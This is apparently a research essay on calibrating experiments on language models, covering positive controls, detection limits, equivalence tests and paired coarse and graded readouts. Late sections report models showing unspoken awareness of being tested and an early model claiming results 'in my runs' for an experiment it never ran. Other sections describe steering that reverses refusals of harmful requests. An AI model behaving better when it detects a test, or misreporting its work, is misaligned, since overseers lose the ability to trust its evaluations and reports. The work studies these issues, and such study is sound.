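*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) takes its positive controls from earlier measurements. It measures how much quality a language model loses when engineers make it cheaper to run. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated each response from 1 to 7 without being told which version of the model wrote it. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan sampled two responses from the unmodified model and subtracted their average rating from the rating of the modified model's response.

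Two modified versions of Qwen2.5-7B used only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers to generate each token, and one of them periodically repaired the errors this caused in the model's stored results. In earlier experiments, the version with repairs had lost 0.59 points and the version without them 1.05, and Kaplan registered both figures as predictions before the new run. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but measured them at 1.07 and 1.67 points, which are 1.8 and 1.6 times the predictions.

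Kaplan attributes the discrepancy to the change from greedy decoding to sampling and the addition of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The hard problems explain most of it, since the losses on the other 180 prompts average about 0.74 and 1.30 points. A control's strength in one setting is evidently only a rough guide to its strength in another. These controls also show only that the instrument can detect a loss of about one point, but Kaplan considers losses as small as 0.3 points important.

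A test should also show no effect when nothing has changed. Kaplan compared the two samples from the unmodified model, where the true difference in quality must be zero, and found a difference of −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Another check used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any difference points to a fault in the code. This check caught two faults during development. In the final run, the difference was +0.05 for Qwen and −0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the interval for Llama just excluded zero. Kaplan could not find the cause.

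A test can pass its positive control and still have too few observations to answer the research question. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, for example, researchers looked for a relationship between brain activity and music ratings within each of 31 listeners. As a positive control, they used the brain recordings to predict how far into the session each trial came, which should be possible because electrode contact and alertness drift over time. The control passed for 29 of the 31 listeners, but the search for relationships with the ratings gave only nine significant results in 248 tests, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance.

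The researchers then generated artificial data containing relationships of known strength and analysed it the same way. With about 30 trials per listener, they detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10% to 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required 314 trials. They concluded that their null result was uninformative about correlations below roughly 0.5.

Planting an effect in the data lets the experimenter choose its exact size, but it tests only the steps after recording. If the refund team edited some of its recorded answers from "no" to "yes", the analysis would detect the changes, but the record would still omit the sentence about loyalty. A control that starts in the prompt or the model's activations tests every step, including recording.

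### Null results without a working control

Two studies from 2026 describe how the lack of a suitable positive control limited their findings. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) had two OpenAI models write 320 programs from five short theories. The models received each theory either as connected prose or as labelled instructions. Panossian measured whether the labelled format made the two models' programs for the same theory behave more alike, on a scale from −2 to 2, with success set at 0.15 or higher. When a scoring program changed one input at a time, the result was 0.031 (p = 0.40).

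Panossian ruled out two technical explanations for this null result: division by numbers close to zero, and a general failure of the programs to respond to the relevant inputs. But the study had no positive control, so it is unknown how large an effect had to be for the study to detect it. This is a serious concern because between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses on each output were exactly zero. Panossian could have added a partial control with little work, by copying some of one model's equations into the other's programs and checking how much copying it took before the measure registered a change.

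*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video that included a ruler. When the researchers relabelled the ruler so that each mark stood for twice the distance, the estimated speed should have doubled, but none of the models responded this way. However, no model had ever responded correctly to a change of scale, so the test had recorded only failures from models. An artificial policy that measured perfectly did get the right score, but arithmetic guaranteed that it would.

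They then tried to create a positive control by giving the models the scale as text, so that the models didn't need to read the ruler. They predicted that the estimates would follow the stated scale and stay the same when they resized the picture. No model's estimates did both, so difficulty reading a ruler cannot be the only cause of the original failure. The models may be unable to convert pixels into distances, or the unfamiliar combination of text and video may have disrupted their estimates. Because the control failed, the researchers also have no model in which their test detects correct use of the scale.

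Where no existing model shows an effect, researchers can sometimes train one to show it, as they have done for reports of concepts planted in a model's activations. But if the trained effect is much stronger than any natural one, a test that detects it could still miss a natural effect.

### Raising the dose

A dose ladder repeats an intervention at several strengths. The lowest dose that the test reliably detects gives a direct estimate of its sensitivity. Take refund requests whose starting margins follow the normal distribution used earlier, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The yes-or-no record responds to increasing pushes as follows:

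| Push added to every margin | Share of answers that change | Expected changes in 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 7% | 14 |
| 2 | 23% | 46 |
| 4 | 72% | 145 |

On the usual sign test, five changes in the same direction give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03, so the team needs at least six. It has an 80% chance of seeing that many when the push is about 0.7. A team that tried only a push of 4 and scaled the result down in proportion would expect 9% of answers to change at a push of 0.5, more than three times the true share. The ladder therefore has to include pushes as small as the effect that matters.

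The experimenter also has to check that each dose changes what it should. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* also edited 80 sound clips in three ways, at four doses each, and recorded how a fixed model's prediction of each clip's calmness changed. One kind of edit, meant to compress changes in loudness, did not alter the intended acoustic property. The paper reported it as a failed manipulation, because the model's response to it could not show whether that property matters.

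In an earlier version, they had also analysed the ladder badly. They averaged the 80 clips at each dose and correlated the four averages with the dose. With four points, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the analysis could not have given a significant result. They replaced it with a separate slope for each clip, which gave them 80 values to test.

High doses of steering can disrupt a model in many ways at once, so each dose needs its own matched control. If the measurement doesn't change at any dose, the result is still ambiguous, because either the intervention or the readout may have failed.

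### The minimum detectable effect

Experimenters can calculate how much a test's noise limits its sensitivity. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test would find with a chosen probability, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

For yes-or-no answers in two separate groups of n trials, where the baseline rate is p, this is approximately

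2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose that the refund model samples its answers and says "yes" 20% of the time. With 200 requests in each condition, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 11 percentage points. (Allowing for the greater variance at the higher rate makes it 12.)

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Khanbayov and colleagues also asked each model to read the ruler, and worked out that a model that ignored it could be right at most a third of the time. With 243 answers per model, they had an 80% chance of detecting better performance only if the model's true accuracy was at least 41%. But the 243 answers came from just 27 video clips, and answers about the same clip tend to agree. Allowing for this raised the required accuracy to between 47% and 51%.

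The formula fails when a coarse readout never changes. If every greedy answer is "no", p is 0, so the standard error and the minimum detectable effect are also 0. The test appears infinitely sensitive, although it missed a 15-point increase in the probability of "yes". A minimum detectable effect describes the recorded quantity, and only a positive control can show whether that quantity responds to the effect of interest.

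Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) calculated these values for the null results in *Outcome Monitors*. They studied AI agents whose software tools sometimes return corrupted results in the expected format, such as a negative price. Their monitor flags the fault and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, it raised the share of tasks completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. They then varied the monitor's message to find out which parts mattered. Agents completed 43 of 114 tasks with a general warning and 40 of 114 with a specific description of the fault, so the added detail made no detectable difference.

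In simulations, the minimum detectable effect was 17 to 19 percentage points for the five null comparisons with 114 pairs of runs, and 23 points for another with 50 pairs. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore warn against treating these null results as evidence that the conditions are equivalent. The monitor's total benefit was about 17 points. By the authors' figures, if one part of the message produced half of that benefit, the tests would have missed it about three times in four.

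Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable effect to which effects can be ruled out. The interval for the specific description runs from −11.4 to +6.1 points, which excludes a benefit of 7 points or more. When nothing was wrong with the tool results, the monitor's messages had an estimated effect of zero, with an interval of only ±5.3 points, although the minimum detectable effect was 17. The simulated minimum detectable effects are close to what the formula gives for two unrelated groups of 114 trials, so the simulations may not have fully accounted for both conditions using the same tasks.

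*JudgeSense* calculates a minimum detectable effect for every combination of judge and task. The effect is how much less often a judge agrees with itself when the instruction is reworded than when the identical instruction is repeated. Of the 87 combinations that *JudgeSense* considered reliable enough to interpret, 36 had an estimated effect smaller than their minimum detectable effect. It calls these results uninformative and does not count them as nulls.

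For one DeepSeek judge choosing between pairs of responses, rewording reduced agreement by 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 1.2. The researchers regard a loss of 2 points as important in practice, but the minimum detectable effect was about 5, so the result could not show whether rewording matters for this judge. However, the label does not suit all 36 combinations. The study reports significant effects in 68 of the 87, so at least 17 of the 36 must have had a significant effect below their minimum detectable effect. This is possible because an estimate is significant at about 2 standard errors from zero, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. Such estimates are evidence of an effect, although they tend to exaggerate its size.

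The researchers also found a loss of sensitivity that a standard error would not reveal. In a pilot, a wrong setting reduced agreement between a judge's answers to identical prompts to 86.4%. Rewording the prompts then appeared to have no effect, because agreement was already low without it. The researchers now do not interpret any combination in which agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

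### Showing that an effect is small

A large p-value cannot show that an effect is absent, since a small or noisy study can produce one even when the effect exists. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that there is an effect large enough to matter, and requires evidence against it. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, Δ. The experimenter must then reject both the hypothesis that the true effect is −Δ or lower and the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher. With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

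Kaplan set Δ at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. One of the optimisations stored Qwen's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Over all 220 prompts, it changed the average rating by +0.01, and even the wider 95% interval, from −0.10 to +0.12, was well inside the limits. This is much stronger evidence than a non-significant difference would be. Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered the average rating by 0.70 points, so the instrument could detect a drop of that size.

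The results for individual subjects are weaker. On the 40 Chinese prompts, the 4-bit model scored 0.16 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to +0.10. The corresponding 90% interval extends to about −0.38, which does not meet Kaplan's own criterion. The result on the hard problems does not meet it either, so the 4-bit model passed in three of the five subjects. Kaplan's abstract nevertheless describes the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original in Chinese at a resolution of 0.3 points, which treats the lack of a significant difference as equivalence.

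Demonstrating equivalence takes more data than the width of an interval might suggest. Kaplan planned for 95% intervals of about ±0.3 in each subject. The matching 90% interval is about ±0.25, so an estimate would have to fall within 0.05 of zero to pass the equivalence test. Even an optimisation that did no harm would pass only about a quarter of the time.

The choice of Δ also needs a reason. Kaplan chose 0.3 partly because it was the resolution of the pilot experiments and partly because the judge had not flagged smaller differences as noticeable. But a small average loss can include serious failures. If one response in twenty fell from a rating of 7 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average loss would be 0.3. Someone who uses the model for medical advice may need a separate limit on the rate of very bad responses.

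A model can also pass an equivalence test because the readout is insensitive. The judge gave 7 to every arithmetic answer from the unmodified Qwen, so a modified version could become slightly worse without losing a point. The 3-bit model, which did clearly worse in the other four subjects, met the criterion for equivalence in arithmetic. Kaplan recognises that these ratings carry little information and relies on checking the numerical answers instead. The refund team with 20,000 answers of "no" in each condition would also pass an equivalence test, however small it set Δ.

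## Adding a second, more sensitive readout

The refund team with 20,000 answers of "no" could also have saved the margin between the logits of "yes" and "no" for each request. The model already computes both logits when it answers, so this would have taken almost no extra work. The margins would have shown whether the sentence about loyalty shifted the model toward either answer without changing its replies.

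In a two-readout design, the experimenter keeps the coarse readout, which is often what matters in practice, and records a graded one on the same trials under the same intervention. Two separate experiments would be a poor substitute because, if one measured answers and the other measured margins with different prompts, a disagreement could come from either the prompts or the readouts.

### Setting up the test

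The graded readout should be measured as close as possible to the point where the model produces the coarse one. For a yes-or-no question, the best choice is usually the margin between "yes" and "no" at the position where the model emits its answer. Under greedy decoding, the sign of that margin determines the answer, so the experimenter knows exactly how the two readouts are related. A probe on a middle layer, by contrast, may respond to information that never affects the answer.

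The matched control, here a sentence about the weather, also needs both readouts. If the refund team recorded only answers in the control, it could not tell whether adding any sentence, regardless of its content, moves the margin.

Controls can have effects of their own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, an open model, towards and away from social events in stories. It used six strengths and the same 100 random seeds in every condition, with one random direction as a control. At a strength of 16, the random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was about 17 points and the fall about 24, so the choice of comparison changes which effect looks larger.

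A random direction also cannot control for a surface feature that raises the score on the readout. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured models' self-reports and behaviour under the same interventions. One control direction came from an instruction to produce a large quantity, with no mention of risk. It steered behaviour more strongly than the risk instruction it was a control for. Directions of this kind also moved one measure based on a personality questionnaire by 0.11 to 0.29, compared with 0.15 to 0.44 for the steering directions. If models express both riskier choices and stronger agreement with questionnaire items by writing larger numbers, the two readouts can match for a reason unrelated to risk.

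The team should fix the analysis before collecting data, because a second readout adds another chance of a false positive. If both tests used the 5% level and were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be nearly 10%. If the team could choose among ten layers to read from, it would be 40%. The plan should name the main readout, its scale, the expected direction and the smallest effect that matters, and state how the team will interpret each combination of results. The team should also correct for the number of tests. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both steering directions excluded zero at a steering strength of 4, but both corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither result met the study's criterion.

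### An example with 200 trials per arm

Suppose a stricter refund model's margins are normally distributed with a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The team gives the model 200 requests with the sentence about the weather and 200 with the sentence about loyalty, which adds 0.4 to the margin. The model answers "yes" to 2 requests in the first arm and 4 in the second.

For the margins, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/200) = 0.15, so

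z = 0.4/0.15 = 2.7

This is significant (p = 0.008). For the answers, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, and the standard error is √[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/200], or 1.2 percentage points, so

z = 1/1.2 = 0.8

This is far from significant (p = 0.41). Since z grows with the square root of the number of trials, the answers need about (2.7/0.8)² times as many trials as the margins to give the same z, or 10.5 times with unrounded figures. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the team needs about 220 requests per arm with margins and about 2,300 with answers. If the model approved half the requests, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, by the earlier formula for splitting a graded variable.

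The team can make the comparison more sensitive by using the same 200 requests in both arms and comparing each request's results across the two. If the sentence's effect on the margin varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.057 and z rises to 7. Pairing helps much less when the team compares answers. If the two requests approved in the control arm are among the four approved in the other arm, only two answers changed, and a sign test on two changes gives p = 0.5.

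A dose series can then connect the two readouts. The team could raise the dose by using stronger claims of loyalty or, in a steering experiment, a larger α. The table shows the expected results of 200 separate requests at each dose, compared with the same control arm.

| Amount added to the margin | "Yes" answers in 200 (control: 2) | z from margins | z from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
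| 1 | 10 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 74 | 20.0 | 10.3 |

The team can use the control margins to predict the third and fourth rows before running them, because an answer should change whenever the push is larger than the request's distance from zero. If the counts match the predictions, the small shift at the lowest dose is probably a weak form of an effect that can change answers. If a probe's reading rises with every dose but the answers never change, even at doses that should move many requests past the boundary, the probe is probably measuring something that doesn't affect the answers.

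### Four possible results

| Graded readout | Coarse readout | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | An effect large enough to change answers, provided the matched control does not produce the same changes |
| Does not move | Does not move | Any effect is below the graded readout's limit of detection, provided a positive control moves it |
| Moves | Does not move | An effect too small to change answers at this operating point, or an unrelated disturbance |
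| Does not move | Moves | Chance, changes that cancel in the average, or a graded readout taken from the wrong place |

When both readouts move, the team should still check that the sizes of the two changes are consistent. In the example, a shift of 0.4 should produce about two extra approvals. If there were 40 instead, the push must have been much larger on some requests than on others, or the scoring program may be faulty.

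When neither readout shows a change, the graded one sets the tighter limit on the size of the effect. If the estimated shift in the margin is zero with a standard error of 0.15, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.3. A shift at the top of that range would produce only one or two extra approvals in 200 requests. The limit applies to the average shift, so a few requests could still have shifted by much more.

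A shift that appears only in the graded readout is easy to overstate. The loyalty sentence affects the stricter refund model, but a shop using that model would see about one extra approval per hundred requests. The shift would matter more if the shop later changed the prompt in a way that brought many requests close to the boundary. These conclusions hold only if the weather sentence doesn't change the margins.

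The remaining combination, in which answers change but the average margin does not, can occur even under greedy decoding. An answer changes only if its own margin crosses zero, but changes in individual margins can cancel out in the average. If 20 requests just below the boundary gain 0.9 and the other 180 lose 0.1, the average change is zero and up to 20 answers flip. A plot of the individual changes would show this. The mismatch can also arise when a model reasons before it answers. If the experimenter measures the probability of "yes" before the reasoning starts, that probability may stay the same while the reasoning leads to a different answer.

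### The older problem of unconscious knowledge

Psychologists have long faced the same problem in experiments on unconscious learning and perception. In a typical study, people respond to a pattern faster than they would by chance, but cannot describe it when asked. They may have learned it unconsciously, or they may have some conscious knowledge that is strong enough to speed up their responses but too weak for the questions to detect.

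Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for ruling this alternative out. The Information Criterion requires the test of awareness to be about the information that improved performance. The Sensitivity Criterion requires that test to be "sensitive to all of the relevant conscious knowledge". Proving that a test is exhaustive is hard, so they suggest making the tests of awareness and performance as similar as possible except for the instructions. If people are encouraged to report everything they know, in the same setting, the awareness test should be at least as sensitive as the performance test.

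They applied both conditions to an experiment in which people pressed a key to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Its position on every seventh trial followed from its positions on four earlier ones. People became faster over thousands of trials, but none could state the rules. However, the target's position on the sixth trial alone made some positions on the seventh twice as likely as others. People could have become faster by learning fragments like this, and the experimenters would not have counted knowledge of them as awareness. The experimenters also tested awareness through a verbal report, without the screen, keys and rapid sequence that might have prompted people's memories.

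Shanks and St. John also describe a different approach, which Reingold and Merikle proposed in 1988. It compares a direct test, whose instructions mention the property of interest, with an otherwise identical indirect test, whose instructions do not. If the indirect test is more sensitive, weak conscious knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference, because people should use that knowledge at least as well when asked about the property directly.

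The parallel with language models is close. The stricter refund model's answers and margins come from the same logits, and the answers discard most of the detail. This is enough to explain how the model can answer "no" when its margin has moved, without supposing that it has knowledge it cannot report.

### A significant and a non-significant result

In the worked example, the margins gave p = 0.008 and the answers p = 0.41. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, explain why such results do not, by themselves, show that one measure is more sensitive. They imagine people who know each newborn baby's weight but not its sex. Girls weigh slightly less on average, so people who guess from weight are right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If they instead report the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between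 the averages is clear. Both results come from the same information, but the first measures how well people can classify one baby, and the second measures how precisely the experimenter can estimate an average.

The remedy is to put both measures on the same scale and test the difference between them. In 2015, two members of the team, Franz and von Luxburg, did this for a 2014 study in which ten Brinke and colleagues claimed that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants were right 49.6% of the time when asked directly. Their reaction times differed clearly on average, but the best rule for classifying single trials from those times was right only 50.6% of the time. The two accuracy rates did not differ significantly.

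Meyen and colleagues also repeated part of a well-known hidden-number experiment with 24 volunteers. A number appeared for 42 milliseconds between two masking patterns, and then a visible number appeared. Volunteers responded 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were above five or both were below it, a highly significant effect. But classifying trials by each volunteer's reaction times was only 54.9% accurate, the same as when volunteers judged the hidden number directly.

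Across 15 influential studies, the original researchers claimed an advantage for the indirect measure in all 44 comparisons, but Meyen and colleagues found a significant one in only 8. One comparison went significantly the other way. The other 35 are inconclusive and do not show that the two measures were equally sensitive. Meyen's team estimated that the original experiment with hidden numbers had only a 46% chance of detecting an advantage of the size they assumed. But they had chosen assumptions that favoured finding an advantage, so the small number of confirmed cases is strong evidence that the usual reasoning was unsafe.

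In the refund example, someone who guessed from a request's margin whether it had contained the sentence about loyalty would be right about 55% of the time, as with the babies. Someone who guessed from the answer would be right 50.5% of the time. The effect is 0.27 standard deviations for the margins and 0.08 for the answers, but these differ by only about 1.6 standard errors (p = 0.12). The results of one run with 200 trials per arm therefore would not be enough on their own to establish that the margin is more sensitive. The team knows that it is more sensitive from the arithmetic that connects the margin to the answer. There is no such arithmetic for a probe or a judge's score, so the team would have to test the difference.

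Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports making a version of this mistake in research on how models decide to refuse requests. With 11 pairs of requests, one effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another did not, which Reblitz-Richardson first headlined as a difference in kind. Comparing the effect sizes directly, with 23 pairs, showed a difference of degree instead. The same research also produced an apparent failure and an apparent success, and adding another measurement changed both results.

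### Refusals that seemed impossible to reverse

The apparent failure involved GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson manipulated the model's reasoning in two directions. Pushing it towards refusal made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but pushing it towards compliance changed none of its seven refusals of harmful requests. This suggested that the model's deliberation could lead only towards refusal.

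The harmless requests started with plenty of room to move towards refusal, while the harmful ones were already at the ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson's measure of the asymmetry was at its maximum of 1.0, and its confidence interval had zero width only because resampling seven identical outcomes always gives the same result. With zero changes in seven, the true rate of change could still be as high as 43% by the rule of three, or 35% by an exact calculation.

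For all but 5.6% of the harmful requests, the model either almost always refused or almost always complied. The obvious next step was to find requests that it refused about half the time, but hardly any existed. Reblitz-Richardson instead varied the manipulation from weak to strong and added an internal readout. The readout was the position of the model's activations along a "refusal direction", computed from the difference between activations for refused and accepted requests.

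At the strong end of the manipulation, 6 of 10 refusals changed, and 5 of 10 changed when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on the same items. The internal readout also moved steadily towards compliance as the manipulation grew stronger, but about one random direction in five moved as far (p = 0.17 to 0.23), so the movement was not specific to refusal. Although the readout at first looked like confirmation from a second instrument, Reblitz-Richardson now relies only on the changed answers.

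A stronger dose eventually overturned the null result, and the change appeared on the coarse readout. The graded readout alone would have been misleading. The evidence that the refusals can be reversed is good, since the same underlying rate would rarely produce both 0 of 7 and 6 of 10 by chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, because six changes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

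A second readout can also show that an intervention worked when the main outcome is already near its limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests, and the effect on refusal was erratic, which made the method look broken. But the same swaps consistently shifted the model's moral judgements. The problem was the refusal readout, because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests.

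### Flips that random directions also produced

The apparent success came from an earlier steering method, which involved pushing models along a "harmfulness" direction. Its effect was measured by how many replies switched between complying and refusing. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, 33% of replies switched in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures seemed to show that the direction helps control refusal, but neither test included random directions of the same size for comparison.

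Reblitz-Richardson later ran that control on Llama with 100 items, 20 random directions and two strengths, and also recorded the margins. The harmfulness direction now changed no replies. It moved every margin the same way, and the average, which had started at −1.8 on the safe side of the boundary, moved a further 2.1 or 2.6 away from zero. Random directions pushed the margins towards zero, where small differences were enough to change replies. At the 95th percentile of the random directions, 61% of replies that had started near zero changed at the lower strength, and 83% at the higher.

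The flip rate ranked the directions in the wrong order. It was zero for a direction with a large and consistent effect, and high for directions that mainly weakened the model's preference. The earlier 23% figure for Llama did not reappear in this test, and the Qwen result still lacks a control. The margins show that the harmfulness direction affects Llama's decision, but they don't support the original evidence for that claim.

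These cases come from one researcher's work on a few open models, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the work includes only the failures someone caught. The resulting advice is to report the answers and the graded readout separately, each with a matched random control.

### When the model's probabilities are unavailable

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Introspection* that reading token probabilities is several orders of magnitude more efficient than estimating small shifts by sampling, but that many commercial models do not provide them. Without these probabilities, experimenters have to build a finer measure from coarse answers.

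Repeated sampling is the simplest method, and it can work well when the measured rate is not near zero. If the first refund team had sampled one answer per request instead of taking the most probable one, the rise from 20% to 35% would have given about 40 approvals in one version and 70 in the other, a clear difference (z = 3.4). Sampling the same request many times is useful for finding its operating point, but spreading the samples over more requests is usually better for estimating an average effect. For the stricter model, with approvals near 1%, this method would still require many samples.

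A forced comparison can detect the same shift with far fewer replies. An experimenter shows a judge one treated and one control reply and asks which is more empathetic, instead of asking whether each one is empathetic. If the treated replies are better by 0.27 standard deviations, as in the worked example, an ideal judge would choose them about 57% of the time. The team would need about 350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with 2,300 replies per arm for a verdict that only 1% to 2% of replies pass. Any general reluctance to say "yes" also stops affecting the result, because the judge must choose one of the two.

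In a forced comparison, the experimenter must show each pair of replies in both orders, in case the judge favours the first, and include control pairs that differ only in some irrelevant respect, such as length. The team would learn nothing about the refund model by comparing two identical refusals, so they would have to show it two requests and ask which one deserves a refund. That is a different task from deciding on one request at a time.

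The team could also move the operating point by adding a second sentence, such as a good reason for the return, and strengthening it until the stricter model approves about 50% of requests. If this sentence adds 3.5 to every margin, the sentence about loyalty would then raise approvals from 50% to about 60%. The team could detect that increase with about 350 requests per arm, without seeing any margins. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two sentences add together. If a good reason weakens or strengthens the effect of loyalty, the result will not apply to the original requests.

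The smallest dose that produces a change can serve as the graded measure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered a model along directions associated with refusal, using eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts. For each direction, it recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. It counted directions that never reached that mark as needing more than 20, since they might work at a higher strength. It also excluded incoherent replies, which strong steering can produce.

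This method needs enough trials at every dose. If the refusal rate starts at 20% and the runs are independent, a rise of 10 points on 100 prompts is less than two standard errors. With eight chances to cross the mark, some directions will cross early by luck, and their estimated doses will be too low. Fitting a curve to all the doses, or repeating the test around the apparent threshold, would reduce this error.

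### Spoken and internal signs of being tested

AI companies now use two readouts for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The coarse readout is whether the model's reply or visible reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The more sensitive readout comes from the model's activations.

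The system card (a company's published account of a model's tests) that Anthropic released for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on awareness that the model does not put into words. A summary of the card, *Evaluation Awareness*, gives this breakdown for the turns in its behavioural tests:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal sign | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
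| Spoken only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Counting only spoken awareness would give a rate of 1.1%, while clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns. The summary also reports internal signs in about 29% of transcripts, so the rate depends heavily on the unit counted (turns or transcripts) as well as the readout.

The internal readout found more cases, but it also appears to have missed many. The model spoke of being tested in 1.1% of turns, which serve as a rough positive control. The internal readout clearly flagged only about a quarter of these (0.3% of all turns), though some of the others may have fallen into the ambiguous group. The overlap is still about four times what two unrelated readouts would produce (6.8% of 1.1% is 0.07%). The two therefore share some signal, but neither can replace the other. To learn how many of the internal-only cases are false alarms, a tester would need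 conversations in which the model has no reason to suspect a test.

Researchers have used a different method to analyse the internals of Anthropic's later models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

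Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares such descriptions with what the model wrote. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported that its new strategy had won "in my runs". The description of its activations at those words indicated that it had never run the experiment. The session had no tools for running code, so readers can check this description against a known fact. In a long simulated conversation about emotional support, the descriptions referred to grading although nobody had mentioned it, and the model behaved well throughout. Anthropic ran this analysis on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the examples cannot show how common such mismatches are.

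Anthropic reported the share of Mythos 5.2 test transcripts in which internal signs of awareness scored 6 or more out of 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that a judge model linked the awareness to a specific choice the tested model made. Reporting only the share that scored 6 or higher turns a ten-point score back into a yes-or-no one, so the eight-percentage-point rise since Mythos 5.1 could reflect a large change in a few transcripts or a small change in many near the cutoff.

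cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A more sensitive measure of awareness cannot supply that estimate. An experimenter would have to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes with it, for example by suppressing its internal representation, an approach that the Mythos Preview card covers in a section of its own.

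## Do models notice concepts planted in their activations?

Suppressing a model's awareness of tests means changing its activations, and the model might notice the change. Researchers study this possibility with concept injection, a form of steering that adds a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations. They then ask the model whether it notices anything. The injection doesn't change the words of the prompt, so the model can't learn about it by reading them.

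Many researchers call a correct report "introspection", but they disagree about what the word requires. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use it for an accurate report that depends causally on the model's internal states and that an outsider without special access could not make. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also require the model to represent facts about its own internal states, such as "my normal representation has changed".

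### Written replies

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test. Lindsey told the model that half the trials would include a "thought" planted by a researcher, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. To get the vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey injected this vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

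A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model works out the concept from its own steered text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable Claude models at the time, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey saw no false claims from the production models in 100 trials without an injection, so the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below about 3%.

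The 20% figure depends heavily on requiring a reply to meet all four conditions. A reply that detects an injection but names the wrong concept counts as a failure. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", one reply denied any injection but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", and it also counted as a failure. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

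The results also depended on injection strength. At low strengths, the models usually denied any injection, and at high strengths they produced garbled text or talked only about the concept. They succeeded most often at strengths of 2 and 4.

Success on this test is good evidence that the model reported that particular injection correctly, but failure is much weaker evidence that the injection left no trace in the model's computation.

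### The probability of "yes"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a similar question of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. A model caches intermediate results for each token it processes, and later tokens draw on them through attention. The researchers injected a concept vector at layers 21 to 42, but only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply to it. They then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, started its answer with "The answer is", and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

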